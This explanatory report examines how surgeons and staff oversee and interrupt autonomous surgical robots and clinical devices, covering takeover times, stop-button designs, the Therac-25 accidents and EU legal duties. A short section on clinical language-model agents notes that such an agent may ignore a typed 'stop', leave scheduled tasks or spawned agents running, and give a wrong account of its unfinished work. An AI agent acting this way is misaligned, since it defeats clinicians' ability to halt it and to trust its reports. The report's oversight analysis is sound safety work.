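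Suppose a robot's cutting tool starts to drift at 5 mm per second. The signal takes 0.3 seconds to travel from the robot to the surgeon and back, and the surgeon recognises the drift as soon as she sees it and reacts in 0.5 seconds. Her correction reaches the robot after 0.8 seconds, when the tool has already drifted 4 mm.

If an artery lies 2 mm ahead, the tool reaches it after 0.4 seconds. By then, the drift has been visible on the surgeon's screen for about a quarter of a second, and her hand hasn't moved yet. If 10 mm of fat lies ahead instead, she has more than enough time to react.

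The next table varies the delays. Its figures are invented except for the round trip of 0.05 seconds, which is roughly the longest average in the Chinese trial.

| Situation | Network round trip | Recognition | Reaction | Distance at 5 mm per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the room, alert | none | instant | 0.5 s | 2.5 mm |
| Remote, fast network, alert | 0.05 s | instant | 0.5 s | 2.7 mm |
| Remote, slow network, alert | 0.3 s | instant | 0.5 s | 4 mm |
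| In the room, slow to notice | none | 2 s | 0.5 s | 12.5 mm |
| Remote, slow network, slow to notice | 0.3 s | 2 s | 0.5 s | 14 mm |

An alert surgeon on a slow network can intervene much sooner than a surgeon in the room who takes two seconds to notice the error. In this example, noticing the error immediately instead of two seconds later prevents 10 mm of unwanted movement, while moving the surgeon from the remote console to the bedside prevents at most 1.5 mm.

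Delay is also less dangerous when the surgeon controls the robot directly, because the instruments move only when she moves them. On a slow connection, she can make a short movement and wait for the picture to catch up, whereas an autonomous robot keeps going until something stops it. Delay is still dangerous under direct control, since the patient can move or start bleeding while she waits.

Some errors leave much more time. When the robot in the SRT-H experiments aimed a clip at both tubes, nothing irreversible had happened yet. A surgeon would have had several seconds to think and could have stepped in before the clip closed, or perhaps afterwards, as long as nobody had cut the tubes. A surgeon is therefore much more useful for catching a wrong decision than a slip of the blade.

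### Why watching is poor preparation for acting

A surgeon who operates by hand knows where the needle is going because she is moving it. She can feel or see how the tissue responds to each stitch, and she has already decided what to do next. If she is only watching, she has to work all this out after something goes wrong. She may also have to align her hand controls with instruments she did not position.

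Neither Wang and colleagues' trial nor the SRT-H experiments tested whether a surgeon can take over in time, because nobody had to take over in an emergency. Research on other automated systems suggests that taking over in time is a serious problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The remote operations in the trial had a median length of about two and a half hours, so if robots ever do such operations alone, their supervisors will typically have to watch for about five times as long.

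A camera view of live surgery is more interesting than a control panel, so surgeons may stay alert for longer than the people in those studies. But staying alert doesn't prevent the loss of practice described earlier, which Bainbridge also warned about. A surgeon who watches a robot sew 200 arteries in a year may sew very few herself, and any case she has to take over will probably be unusual.

Driving research gives a rough idea of how long a takeover takes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking back control from an automated car. The drivers took a little under three seconds on average. In three seconds, the drifting tool in the earlier example would travel 15 mm.

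Surgeons could take over faster or slower than drivers. Drivers responded more quickly in urgent situations, and a supervising surgeon isn't looking at her phone. But a driver in these studies usually gets an alarm and may only have to brake or steer, while the surgeon may get no alarm and has to know which stitches will hold. A person can also make a quick first movement before understanding the situation.

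Robots that correct their own mistakes make the supervisor's job harder in another way. At six corrections per procedure, the SRT-H robot made about 48 visible mistakes across its eight operations and recovered from all of them. A supervisor who stepped in at every mistake would have interrupted 48 times unnecessarily and might have made some of the mistakes worse. If she learned to wait, she would be slower to act on the next mistake, which might be one the robot couldn't fix.

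The robot could help the surgeon by showing what it is about to do. The SRT-H planner already produces its instructions in words, so a screen could display "correcting, moving left" when the robot has detected its mistake. If the clip was heading for the wrong tube and the screen showed only the next routine step, she would know that the robot had not detected the error. But the planner chose the right correction only 70% of the time, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, so a reassuring message would not always mean that the robot's next move was right.

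### Ways to gain time

**A local surgeon on standby** removes the network delay and can continue the operation if the connection fails. She is little help in recognizing problems sooner unless she follows the operation closely, and then she has the same trouble staying alert as any other supervisor. Needing a surgeon on site also undermines one of the main reasons for telesurgery, treating patients in places that have no specialist.

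But the local surgeon may not need the specialist's full skill. If the connection fails during a kidney operation, someone has to control the bleeding and keep the patient stable until the network recovers or another surgeon arrives. A general surgeon may be able to do that even if she couldn't remove the tumour. Wang and colleagues had a local surgeon and a back-up console ready for every remote patient, so we can't tell from their trial how safe telesurgery would be with less backup.

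**Limits on the robot's motion** give the surgeon more time to prevent an injury by keeping the tool out of a forbidden area or slowing it near a delicate structure. The highest safe speed is the distance to the structure divided by the total delay. With an artery 2 mm away and a delay of 0.8 seconds, that is 2.5 mm per second, half the speed in the earlier example.

If the surgeon also needs two seconds to notice a problem, the limit falls to about 0.7 mm per second. A 30 mm cut would then take 42 seconds instead of six. That speed might be acceptable next to an artery but not for a whole operation, since a longer operation has its own risks.

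The robot also has to locate the artery accurately, because a boundary drawn on an earlier scan could end up on the wrong side of the vessel if the tissue has moved. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* cites persistent problems with tracking the patient and matching the scan to the body, even though bone is rigid. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* gives breathing motion and the closeness of the great vessels as reasons why autonomous functions will probably come later in chest surgery.

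Automatic control at the patient's side gives the fastest protection. If a sensor on the robot detected an unexpected force and stopped the tool within 0.05 seconds, the tool would travel only 0.25 mm. The dental implant robot similarly uses automatic control to follow the patient's head. A surgeon, whether in the room or in another city, could not compensate for each head movement in time.

Local control is also the only one of these remedies that can work at the moment a remote surgeon loses her connection. But it makes the robot more autonomous, so supporters of telesurgery can't promise both that the robot will handle a lost connection and that a surgeon controls it at all times.

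The main weakness of the automatic protection is that it may fail for the same reason the robot does. If the robot cuts an artery because the artery looked like fat on its camera, a safety check that used the same camera would make the same mistake. A force sensor or a second camera might detect the error. The check can also halt the robot halfway through a stitch when nothing is wrong.

**A planned handover** removes the need for the surgeon to react quickly. The robot stops at an agreed point where the patient can safely wait, and the surgeon either takes control or approves the next step. The SRT-H robot already pauses for people to load clips and change tools. A surgeon could use the pause before the cut to check that each clip is on the right tube, which would take perhaps ten seconds.

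Checks like these bring the surgeon back into a few decisions, but adding one at every step would be a burden. Ten seconds at each of the 17 steps would add almost three minutes to a procedure that takes about five, and a surgeon who approved 17 routine steps in a row might stop looking carefully. It makes more sense to reserve the checks for irreversible steps, such as cutting the duct.

Telesurgery teams could plan in the same way. Before a remote surgeon clamps the artery to a kidney, the team could test the back-up line and confirm that the local surgeon is at the second console. If the connection had become unreliable, the local surgeon could take over before the clamp went on. The clamp cuts off the kidney's blood supply, and in the Chinese trial it typically stayed on for 16 to 20 minutes. If the connection failed during that time, the local surgeon would have limited time to finish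 the repair.

A planned handover doesn't protect against sudden errors between the checks, and automatic control can't determine whether the plan suits the patient. A sensible design would therefore have the robot's own controls handle dangers that develop in under a second, and leave the surgeon the decisions she has time to think about. If part of a task involves dangers that are too fast for her to react to and that the robot can't reliably detect, she should do that part by hand.

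Hospitals could measure how much time their own surgeons need to take over. A trainer could cut the connection or make the robot drift without warning, in a simulator or on animal tissue, and time how long the surgeon takes to make the tissue safe. The trainer should keep timing after the surgeon touches the controls, because she may hold them for some time before she knows what to do. Some sessions should also run for an hour without problems before the failure, since a surgeon who expects an emergency in the next few minutes will respond much faster than one who has stopped expecting it.

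## Stop buttons and other ways to interrupt a clinical system

A surgeon can press a stop button in under a second, but she may need half a minute to work out how to finish a robot's stitch. Whether stopping helps depends on what the machine was doing for the patient. If a radiotherapy machine switches off, the patient gets no more radiation. If a ventilator switches off, a patient who can't breathe unaided is in danger within minutes. Stopping an infusion that maintains someone's blood pressure can make the pressure collapse about as quickly, and a robot that freezes while sewing an artery leaves the cut half closed.

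Switching a device off can also be safe for a while and then become dangerous. People with type 1 diabetes can take off an insulin pump to shower, but after a night without insulin they may be seriously ill. A manufacturer that claims its device has a safe state therefore has to say how long that state remains safe and for which patients. A ventilator may have no safe state unless someone is at the bedside with a breathing bag.

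### How sure to be before stopping

The earlier calculation for the artery robot becomes simpler if a prompt stop would prevent all the harm from a fault. Let S again be the harm that stopping does, p the probability of a fault, and F the harm that the fault does if the machine carries on. The user should stop when:

p > S / F

Suppose a fault in the robot would do 20 units of harm (all the values here are invented). Between stitches, with the artery clamped, stopping does 1 unit of harm, so the surgeon should stop if she puts the chance of a fault above 1/20, or 5%. With the needle halfway through the artery wall, a critical phase, stopping does 15 units of harm and the threshold rises to 15/20, or 75%. If she sees an odd movement and thinks it 30% likely to be a fault, she should stop between stitches but not in the middle of one. If stopping would do more harm than the fault, she shouldn't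 stop even when she is certain there is a fault.

This threshold compares only stopping at once with carrying on, but a designer can add a third option. Suppose the button makes the robot finish the stitch and then stop, which lowers S from 15 to 1, and a real fault would do 6 units of harm in the meantime. The average harm is then 1 + 6p. At a 30% chance of a fault, the average harm is 15 units from stopping at once, 6 from carrying on, and 2.8 from finishing the stitch first. Finishing first does less harm on average than carrying on whenever p is above 1/14, or about 7%, so a modest suspicion of a fault now justifies pressing the button in the critical phase.

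Stopping at once becomes the best choice if the stitch itself is causing the harm. If the needle is tearing the artery, the fault might do 18 of its 20 units of harm before the stitch ends. A surgeon who is 90% sure of the fault would then expect 15 units of harm from stopping at once, 17.2 from finishing the stitch and then stopping, and 18 from carrying on.

### Eight ways to stop

The table compares eight designs. Many devices need more than one of them.

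| Design | What it does | When it is safe | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate power cut | Removes power at once | The patient can do without the machine | Ends treatment the patient depends on |
| Controlled stop | Slows the machine and switches off its tools in a set order | There is time and space to slow down | The tool does damage while it slows |
| Hold in position | Keeps the instruments still, with the power on | The tissue is still and the grip is gentle | The patient moves against a rigid instrument |
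| Pedal that must stay pressed | Runs the machine only while somebody presses | Stopping at any moment is harmless | The foot slips, or the user presses out of habit |
| Pause and resume | Interrupts treatment and keeps the settings | Staff know the cause and the patient hasn't changed | Staff resume without finding the fault |
| Finish the current step | Completes the step, then stops | The step is short and the fault lies elsewhere | The step itself does the damage |
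| Return to a preset treatment | Replaces automatic adjustment with a fixed setting | The fixed setting suits the patient for now | The patient's needs change |
| Handover to a person | Passes control to a clinician | Someone trained and informed is ready | Nobody takes control, or they don't know what has happened |

An immediate power cut suits a radiotherapy beam. A switch that breaks the circuit directly also works when the software has failed. A robot that mills bone for a knee replacement probably needs a controlled stop, in which it lifts the cutter clear, stops the cutter spinning and then stops the arm. If the arm stopped first, the cutter would keep grinding in one place.

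During gallbladder surgery, an instrument may hold the liver out of the way. If it let go, the liver could drop over the place where the surgeon is working, so the instrument should hold its position. But if the patient coughs, a completely rigid arm could tear the liver. A better design would limit the force and give way slightly.

A pedal works well for a laser that removes a patch of skin, because each pulse is separate and the surgeon can stop between any two by lifting her foot. It also stops the laser if she faints or walks away. The same pedal would be a poor choice for the artery robot, since a slip of the foot could stop the needle halfway through the artery wall.

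A dialysis machine can pause when the patient bends an arm and blocks the tube. The nurse then straightens the tube and resumes treatment, but if this takes too long, the blood in the machine may clot. A surgical robot that has begun to close a clip on an artery should usually finish, because a half-closed clip can slip off.

A ventilator that adjusts oxygen automatically could return to a fixed concentration when the sensor falls off the patient's finger. A machine that adjusts anaesthetic based on brain waves could hand control to the anaesthetist when it loses the signal. The anaesthetist would need to know how much drug the patient had already received to avoid giving too much.

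For the artery robot, a sensible design would respond to the first press of the stop button by finishing the stitch, holding the edges together and then handing over to the surgeon. A second press could freeze the robot at once, for the rare case in which the needle is doing the damage. However, a frightened surgeon may press twice by accident.

### What the standards and the FDA ask for

For surgical robots, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Medical electrical equipment* (2019) defines a "protective stop", which halts motion to control a risk but leaves the system able to help staff resume. A person or the software can trigger this stop, which can also cut energy to the instruments. The IEC distinguishes it from an emergency stop. An annex gives equations for stopping performance and minimum distances, which matter because a moving arm takes time to halt.

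The IEC also requires manufacturers to ensure there is no unacceptable risk if the robot loses some control of its instruments or if the information needed for surgery degrades. A stop that froze the arms and blanked the surgeon's camera picture might well fail the second requirement.

*Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) explains the reasoning behind the standard, whose working group Chinzei led. A surgeon who controls a robot directly has to watch its movement continuously, and the robot has to stop quickly when she tells it to. But she is looking at a picture from inside the patient, so she can't see a robot arm about to hit the patient's face. The standard therefore lets an assistant or nurse watch the outside of the robot and react. That person also needs a stop control within reach.

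The draft that Chinzei describes contained no requirements specific to autonomous robots, because the working group wanted more experience first. It therefore left manufacturers to decide whether an autonomous robot should stop in the middle of a stitch or finish it. The IEC's technical report on autonomy (2017) covers operators' reaction time and whether they can detect malfunctions, but Chinzei notes that it isn't mandatory. A draft revision of the robot standard, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), is now open for comment.

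Closed-loop devices have their own IEC standard, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers follow. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) adds nonbinding advice on fallback modes, alarms and manual control. A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops working as usual.

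In the FDA's example, a sensor comes off while a device is delivering a drug. The device alerts the user and continues at a preset rate. Its screen should show how much of the drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs, the reason for the change and how to fix the problem. Before automatic delivery resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter anything they gave in the meantime. Suppose the limit is 10 mg an hour and a nurse gave 4 mg by hand. If that dose wasn't entered, the device could deliver another 10 mg and take the total to 14 mg.

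The FDA also recommends that a fallback mode not impede a user who wants to take over. It advises designers to allow for the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, and to verify that users can do what the fallback mode requires. This last recommendation is probably the most useful, because a fallback that seems sound in the design may work only if a nurse is already in the room.

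Ordinary alarms may not be enough for a closed-loop device, because the device can mask the change that would have triggered them. In a hypothetical case, a patient is bleeding internally, and a pump keeps their blood pressure normal by raising a drug from 2 units an hour to 10. The blood pressure alarm does not sound, whereas a nurse raising the dose by hand would have noticed that something was wrong. By the time the pump reaches its limit, the patient depends on five times the original dose, and stopping the pump would be far more dangerous than at the start. The FDA therefore wants devices to warn users when they approach their limits, for example when delivery has stayed at the maximum for longer than expected.

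Limits on treatment can make a late stop less harmful. The FDA suggests capping the total dose, including drug that has not yet taken effect. It also gives the example of an anaesthesia machine that should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the level in ordinary air. The FDA recommends logging mode changes and clinicians' interventions. Its guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, but if a control algorithm learned from data, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer discuss the algorithm's design and test plan with the agency.

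### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which installed 11 in the US and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

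*The Operator Interface*, part of their account, describes two ways the machine could shut down after detecting an error. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. A "treatment pause", which was supposed to be less serious, let the operator continue by pressing a single key, P for "proceed".

In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine paused about five seconds into a treatment and the screen showed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed P to try again, which was standard procedure, and the patient received an overdose. The machine could pause up to 40 times a day, usually without harming anyone, so operators had come to believe it was safe to continue.

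At 40 pauses a day, an operator would see about 10,000 in a working year. If just one of them were dangerous, an operator who always pressed P would be right 9,999 times. If F were 20, stopping to investigate a pause would be worthwhile only if it caused less than 0.002 units of harm. So telling operators to be more careful would probably not have helped for long. They needed a message that distinguished dangerous pauses from harmless ones, and an independent measurement of the dose before they could resume.

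The manufacturer made a similar mistake with a whole machine. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, the company claimed that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem. Nobody could find one. The machine went back into service on 7 April and overdosed another patient four days later.

Staff had also dismissed evidence from the first known victim, a woman in Marietta, Georgia. She told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. Her skin felt warm but had no marks yet.

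Leveson and Turner warn against blaming a serious accident on a single cause, and the P key was only one of several causes here. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous setting. The Therac-25 relied more on software for protection, and the manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. Investigators later found related faults in the Therac-20's software, but these faults had injured nobody because the hardware stopped the machine. After the 1987 recall, the manufacturer added hardware safeguards to the Therac-25. An emergency stop also needs to work independently of the software, since a button that only sends a request to faulty software may do nothing.

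### Faults and sudden stops in surgical robots

*Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* describes how staff should respond when a robot develops a fault. A yellow light means they can follow the instructions on the screen and continue. A red light means they have to restart the system. If several restarts fail, they remove the robot and finish by keyhole or open surgery. The console also has an emergency brake, which staff should touch only in an emergency.

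In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh and colleagues summarised failure rates from individual hospitals. Robots malfunctioned in an average of 3% of operations, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 8.0%. Surgeons converted to another technique because of a failure in an average of 0.9% of operations, or four or five a year at a hospital that does 500 robotic operations.

The conversion rate is much lower in national data. Alemzadeh and colleagues also counted 10,624 reports to the FDA between 2000 and 2013, when surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, 7.3% of the reported events led to a conversion and 3.1% to a restart. That is about 780 conversions, or 0.04% of operations, roughly a twentieth of the hospitals' average. A gap this large suggests that most conversions were never reported to the FDA, although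 hospitals that publish their failures may also have had unusual trouble.

Neither set of figures counts emergency stop presses, so neither can show how often surgeons stopped a robot that was working properly or hesitated to stop one that wasn't.

Restarts can be slow. *Prospective Comparative Cohort Study of the Initial Learning Curve of HugoTM RAS* covered 50 hernia repairs with the Hugo robot. One failure required a 25-minute reboot, though the patient was not harmed. Twenty-five minutes is longer than surgeons in the Chinese telesurgery trial typically kept a kidney's artery clamped. If the robot failed just after clamping, the team should probably convert without waiting for a restart.

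*Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo™ RAS* reports 12 yellow and 5 red errors in 132 operations. The team had to restart the whole system during one operation, which lasted more than six hours. Eight of the 17 errors happened in the first nine operations, so a team needs its fallback plan most when the robot is new.

Some procedures are easier to finish by hand. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) analysed 521 FDA reports on robot-assisted hip replacement. They found 546 problems, of which 304 (55.7%) were hardware failures during surgery. The consequences included delays and switching to the manual technique. A surgeon who has replaced many hips without a robot can make that switch fairly calmly, but one who trained almost entirely with the robot may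 find it harder.

A surgical robot can also stop unexpectedly. *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* describes two sudden stoppages during chest operations. One robot stopped after it detected abnormal electrical energy while a doctor was using an electric scalpel. The other lost power when its cable came unplugged. None of the 15 patients whose operations had problems suffered a complication during surgery, but the numbers are too small to show that sudden stops are safe.

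Automatic checks sometimes fail to stop a robot that should not be in use. In November 2025, Intuitive Surgical sent hospitals urgent stop-use letters about its da Vinci 5 robot, according to an FDA recall record. A software error had allowed arms to remain in clinical use after they failed a diagnostic test meant to find bent screws before they broke.

*When seconds matter*, a review of emergency robotic surgery, recommends that teams agree on troubleshooting steps in advance, practise them in simulations, and promptly convert to surgery without the robot if an error persists. A team could, for example, allow itself one restart before converting, so that it isn't tempted to keep restarting the robot while the patient waits.

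### Stopping a software agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Its tools might let it read records, order blood tests or message patients, and its permissions determine which tools it may use and for whom. Liu and Liu describe clinical software that can prepare orders for release and start multi-step tasks, so an agent may have several actions under way when somebody wants to stop it.

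Suppose a nurse sees the agent order the wrong drug and types "stop" into its chat window. This only adds text to the model's input, and the model may not obey it. The stop should therefore act on the agent's tools and permissions. If the hospital's record system withdraws the agent's right to place orders, it will reject the next order whatever the model writes. The stop must also apply to tasks the agent has scheduled for later and any other agents it has started, since these may keep running after the chat window is closed.

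Taking away every permission at once can also cause harm. In the earlier warfarin example, the agent could no longer change the treatment but could still track the overdue blood test. If a hospital shuts the agent down completely, it has to assign a person to track the test. Staff should also get the list of unfinished work from the record system, because the agent's own account of its work may be wrong.

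Even a stop that works perfectly does not undo orders already sent. For example, an agent switching a patient from one blood thinner to another might be stopped by a nurse after it has cancelled the old drug but before it has ordered the new one. The patient would then have no protection against clots. The designer could prevent this by having the record system accept both changes together or neither.

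Staff should handle an order according to how far it has progressed. The pharmacy can hold an order it has not filled until a clinician decides whether to keep it. If an infusion is running, a clinician at the bedside has to weigh the harm of stopping it. If the patient has swallowed the tablets, cancelling the order changes only the record, and somebody needs to check the patient. If the agent has told a patient at home to skip tonight's dose, someone has to phone the patient.

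Automatically cancelling all of an agent's orders when it is stopped would be simpler than having a clinician review them, but could be worse. If the agent has sent 40 orders and 2 are wrong, cancelling them all removes 38 correct ones, perhaps including an antibiotic for a dangerous infection. But a clinician who spent a minute reviewing each order would need 40 minutes, so the record system should list first the orders that will take effect soonest or could do the most harm.

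Restarting an agent can also duplicate an order. If the agent lost its connection just after sending the order, it may send it again, and the patient could get two doses. Giving each order a unique number would let the record system reject the second copy.

### Testing the stop

Testers can learn more about how stopping a device affects the patient by interrupting it in a simulator or on animal tissue, because timing how fast it halts doesn't show that effect. For closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends tests that include a patient or a model of one, such as an animal or a computer simulation. Testers can press the stop button thousands of times on a simulated patient without hurting anyone.

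To test accidental presses, testers should press the stop button when nothing is wrong, at every step of the procedure. For the gallbladder robot described earlier, ten presses at each of its 17 steps would make 170 trials. The average harm at each step estimates S, and the steps with the highest values are the critical phases. The designer can then change what the button does in those steps.

A cover over the button would prevent some accidental presses but slow down the necessary ones. Suppose that staff knock an uncovered button 20 times in 10,000 operations, doing 3 units of harm each time, and that a cover would prevent 18 of these accidents, or 54 units of harm. Suppose also that the same operations include 10 real emergencies. If the extra second needed to lift the cover adds 4 units of harm to each emergency, the cover adds 40 units in total and is worth having. If the extra second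 adds 6 units, the total is 60 and the cover does more harm than good.

Testers can measure the effect of delay by introducing a fault and pressing the button after one, three and ten seconds. If the time budget from the previous section shows that people need three seconds to respond, and a press at three seconds prevents almost none of the harm, the button offers almost no protection against that fault and the device needs an automatic stop. Delay can also make stopping more harmful. A surgeon who notices a problem between stitches, when S is 1, may not press the button until the needle is back in the artery and S is 15.

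To check how the device restarts, testers should first leave the fault in place and try to resume. The device should not restart as if nothing had happened. They should then repair the fault but change the patient's situation, by moving the patient or giving a drug by hand, and check that the device prompts staff for the new information. Once the device is in ordinary use, hospitals can keep checking restarts in its logs. If staff nearly always resume within two seconds of a pause, they are probably no longer reading the message, as happened with the Therac-25.

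Finally, testers should keep measuring the patient's condition after the machine stops. They should watch oxygen levels for a few minutes after a ventilator stops, and glucose for several hours after an insulin pump stops, because insulin already under the skin keeps working. For an artery repair, they should continue the test until the clamps are off and the stitches have held.

The people in these tests should be those who would respond in practice, including night staff. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's guide to EU rules on medical AI, advises manufacturers to name who can stop or override the system and what training they need. The hospital must also know how soon that person can arrive. If a device can hold a patient safely for 20 minutes and the only surgeon who can take over lives 35 minutes away, the patient has no safe state at that hospital at night.

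## What the law requires when oversight and risk reduction conflict

Two EU laws affect how a company selling the artery robot in the EU can design its stop button. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of their devices as far as possible. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt a high-risk AI system, although this duty doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028. One design can often satisfy both laws, because a person who steps in at the right time prevents injuries. The laws conflict when giving people a way to step in would injure more patients than it protects.

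### The duty to reduce risk

The Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Suppose that making the robot sew more slowly would prevent 1 injury in every 10,000 operations but cause 4 by keeping the artery clamped for longer. The manufacturer then has no duty to slow the robot down.

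The manufacturer must also choose its safety measures in a set order, starting with safe design and manufacture. For risks that design can't eliminate, it must add protective measures where appropriate, including alarms. Warnings and training come last. Suppose surgeons keep pressing the stop button mid-stitch. Having the robot finish the stitch before it stops is a design change, a tone that sounds during each stitch is a protective measure, and a line in the manual telling surgeons not to press the button then is only information. If the design change is feasible, the manufacturer can't rely on the manual instead.

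The manufacturer also cannot leave these injuries out of its risk assessment on the grounds that the surgeon should have known better. Manufacturers must estimate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is foreseeable that a surgeon who sees an odd movement will press the button. They must also reduce the risks of use error that come from a device's ergonomics or surroundings, such as the risk that a sleeve catches the button.

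The remaining risk must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. The manufacturer must judge this for each hazard and for the device as a whole. The overall judgment matters most for a stop button, which lowers the risk from faults but adds a risk from stopping.

### The duty to allow oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

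The duty is flexible because oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and people need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The manufacturer can build the measures into the robot, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Hogan Lovells explains.

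Article 14 does not require a human in the loop for medical devices. When AI identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the article forbids acting on the match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers could have required confirmation of each case for medical devices too, but they didn't. The prostate software described earlier would therefore probably be allowed to clear scans by itself, provided that a radiologist could overrule it and someone monitored its performance.

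The Medical Device Regulation has no specific duty of human oversight. Shojaei and colleagues find only a partial counterpart in its section on software, whose safety requirements might imply some means of override. A manufacturer that follows the device law alone must therefore count an injury from an unnecessary stop the same way it counts one from a misplaced stitch. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that someone be able to intervene.

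### An invented risk file

In a risk file, a manufacturer records a device's hazards and what it has done about them. Suppose the artery robot's file compares three designs. The table gives invented figures for the number of patients injured per 10,000 operations with each design.

| Design | Injuries from uncorrected faults | Injuries from needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop: the button freezes the robot at once | 2 | 15 | 17 |
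| No stop: nobody can interrupt the repair | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Delayed stop: the robot continues to the next safe point | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The immediate stop prevents 8 of the 10 injuries that faults would otherwise cause. But it causes 15 others, so patients would be safer with no button than with an immediate stop. The delayed stop prevents 6 of the 10 and causes 1 other.

If every injury counts equally, the duty to reduce risk favours the delayed stop. A manufacturer that could have built a robot that caused 5 injuries would struggle to argue that it had reduced risk as far as possible by building one with no stop, which caused 10, or an immediate stop, which caused 17. The immediate stop might not be acceptable at all. If surgeons sewing by hand caused 12 such injuries, adding an immediate stop would turn a robot that was safer than a surgeon into one that was more dangerous.

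The robot that nobody can stop would almost certainly breach Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight while the robot is working, even if the surgeon approves the plan and can decide not to use the robot. The immediate stop looks like the design the Act favours, but it may also breach Article 14, because a button that leaves a needle halfway through an artery wall doesn't bring the robot to a halt in a safe state. The 15 injuries would be good evidence of that.

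The delayed stop fits the wording best, as long as the next safe point comes soon enough for the surgeon's decision to matter. A five-second delay to finish a stitch probably qualifies, but a ten-minute delay to finish the repair would be little different from having no button.

The result can change if some injuries are worse than others. Let an injury from an uncorrected fault be k times as bad as one from a needless stop. The total harm is 2k + 15 with the immediate stop, 10k with no stop, and 4k + 1 with the delayed stop. The delayed stop does the least harm when k is between 1/6 and 7. If faults usually killed the patient and needless stops usually caused a treatable bleed, k might be above 7, and the duty to reduce risk would favour the immediate stop.

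A manufacturer wouldn't know these figures when it first sold the robot. On average, 500 operations would lead to 0.85 injuries with the immediate stop, 0.5 with no stop and 0.25 with the delayed stop. Even with the immediate stop, there would be about a 43% chance of no injuries. The first risk file would therefore depend mostly on tests in simulators and on animal tissue.

The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to update their risk estimates from experience after the device goes on sale, and to change their safety measures if necessary. Shojaei and colleagues describe how logs of what users did and when they overrode the system could help with their prostate software. For the artery robot, a log of every press of the stop button and what the needle was doing at the time would help show how many stops were needless. The manufacturer would also have to report serious incidents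 to the authorities, generally within 10 or 15 days depending on the harm.

### The joint guidance on surgical robots

In June 2025 the European Commission's health department published MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers on how the two laws apply together. The Artificial Intelligence Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, both made up of member-state representatives, endorsed it. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't represent the Commission's official position. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of either law. But notified bodies, the independent certifiers who assess medical devices, will probably take the guidance seriously.

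MDCG 2025-6 states in its answer to Question 18 that manufacturers are legally required to design for human oversight. A system should have built-in limits that it can't override by itself, respond to its human operator, and allow people to intervene in critical decisions.

Question 19 is whether oversight can form part of ordinary risk management, for example as a stop button. The groups answer that it could, and they repeat the Medical Device Regulation's order of safe design, then protective measures, then information. In their example of a surgical robot supervised by a clinician, they write that the software of a highly autonomous device "should not allow human intervention in critical parts of the surgical operation", and add "whereby leaving the patient at risk".

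Those last words are ambiguous. The groups may mean that nobody should be able to intervene during a critical part, because any intervention would endanger the patient. The artery robot's stop button would then not work during a stitch. Or they may mean that the software should block only dangerous interventions, in which case the surgeon could press the button at any time, as long as the robot didn't stop in a dangerous position.

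The milder meaning makes more sense, because a disabled button would leave the patient at risk if the needle were tearing the artery. The groups also say that the clinician's power to override can vary and that the manufacturer must address the matter in its risk assessment. The manufacturer would have little to decide there if the software had to block every intervention.

The groups want people to be able to intervene in critical decisions but not in critical parts of an operation. These two answers also seem to contradict each other, but they are compatible if a decision is different from a movement already under way. For example, a surgeon should be able to stop a robot that is about to clip the wrong tube, but usually not one that has half closed a clip on the right artery.

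The guidance has no test for when a part of an operation is critical and no limit on how long a delayed stop may take, so manufacturers have to work these out themselves. Few products are likely to count as highly autonomous for now, since Lee and colleagues found no level 4 robot among those cleared in the US up to 2023. The groups call the document a first set of answers and intend to develop it.

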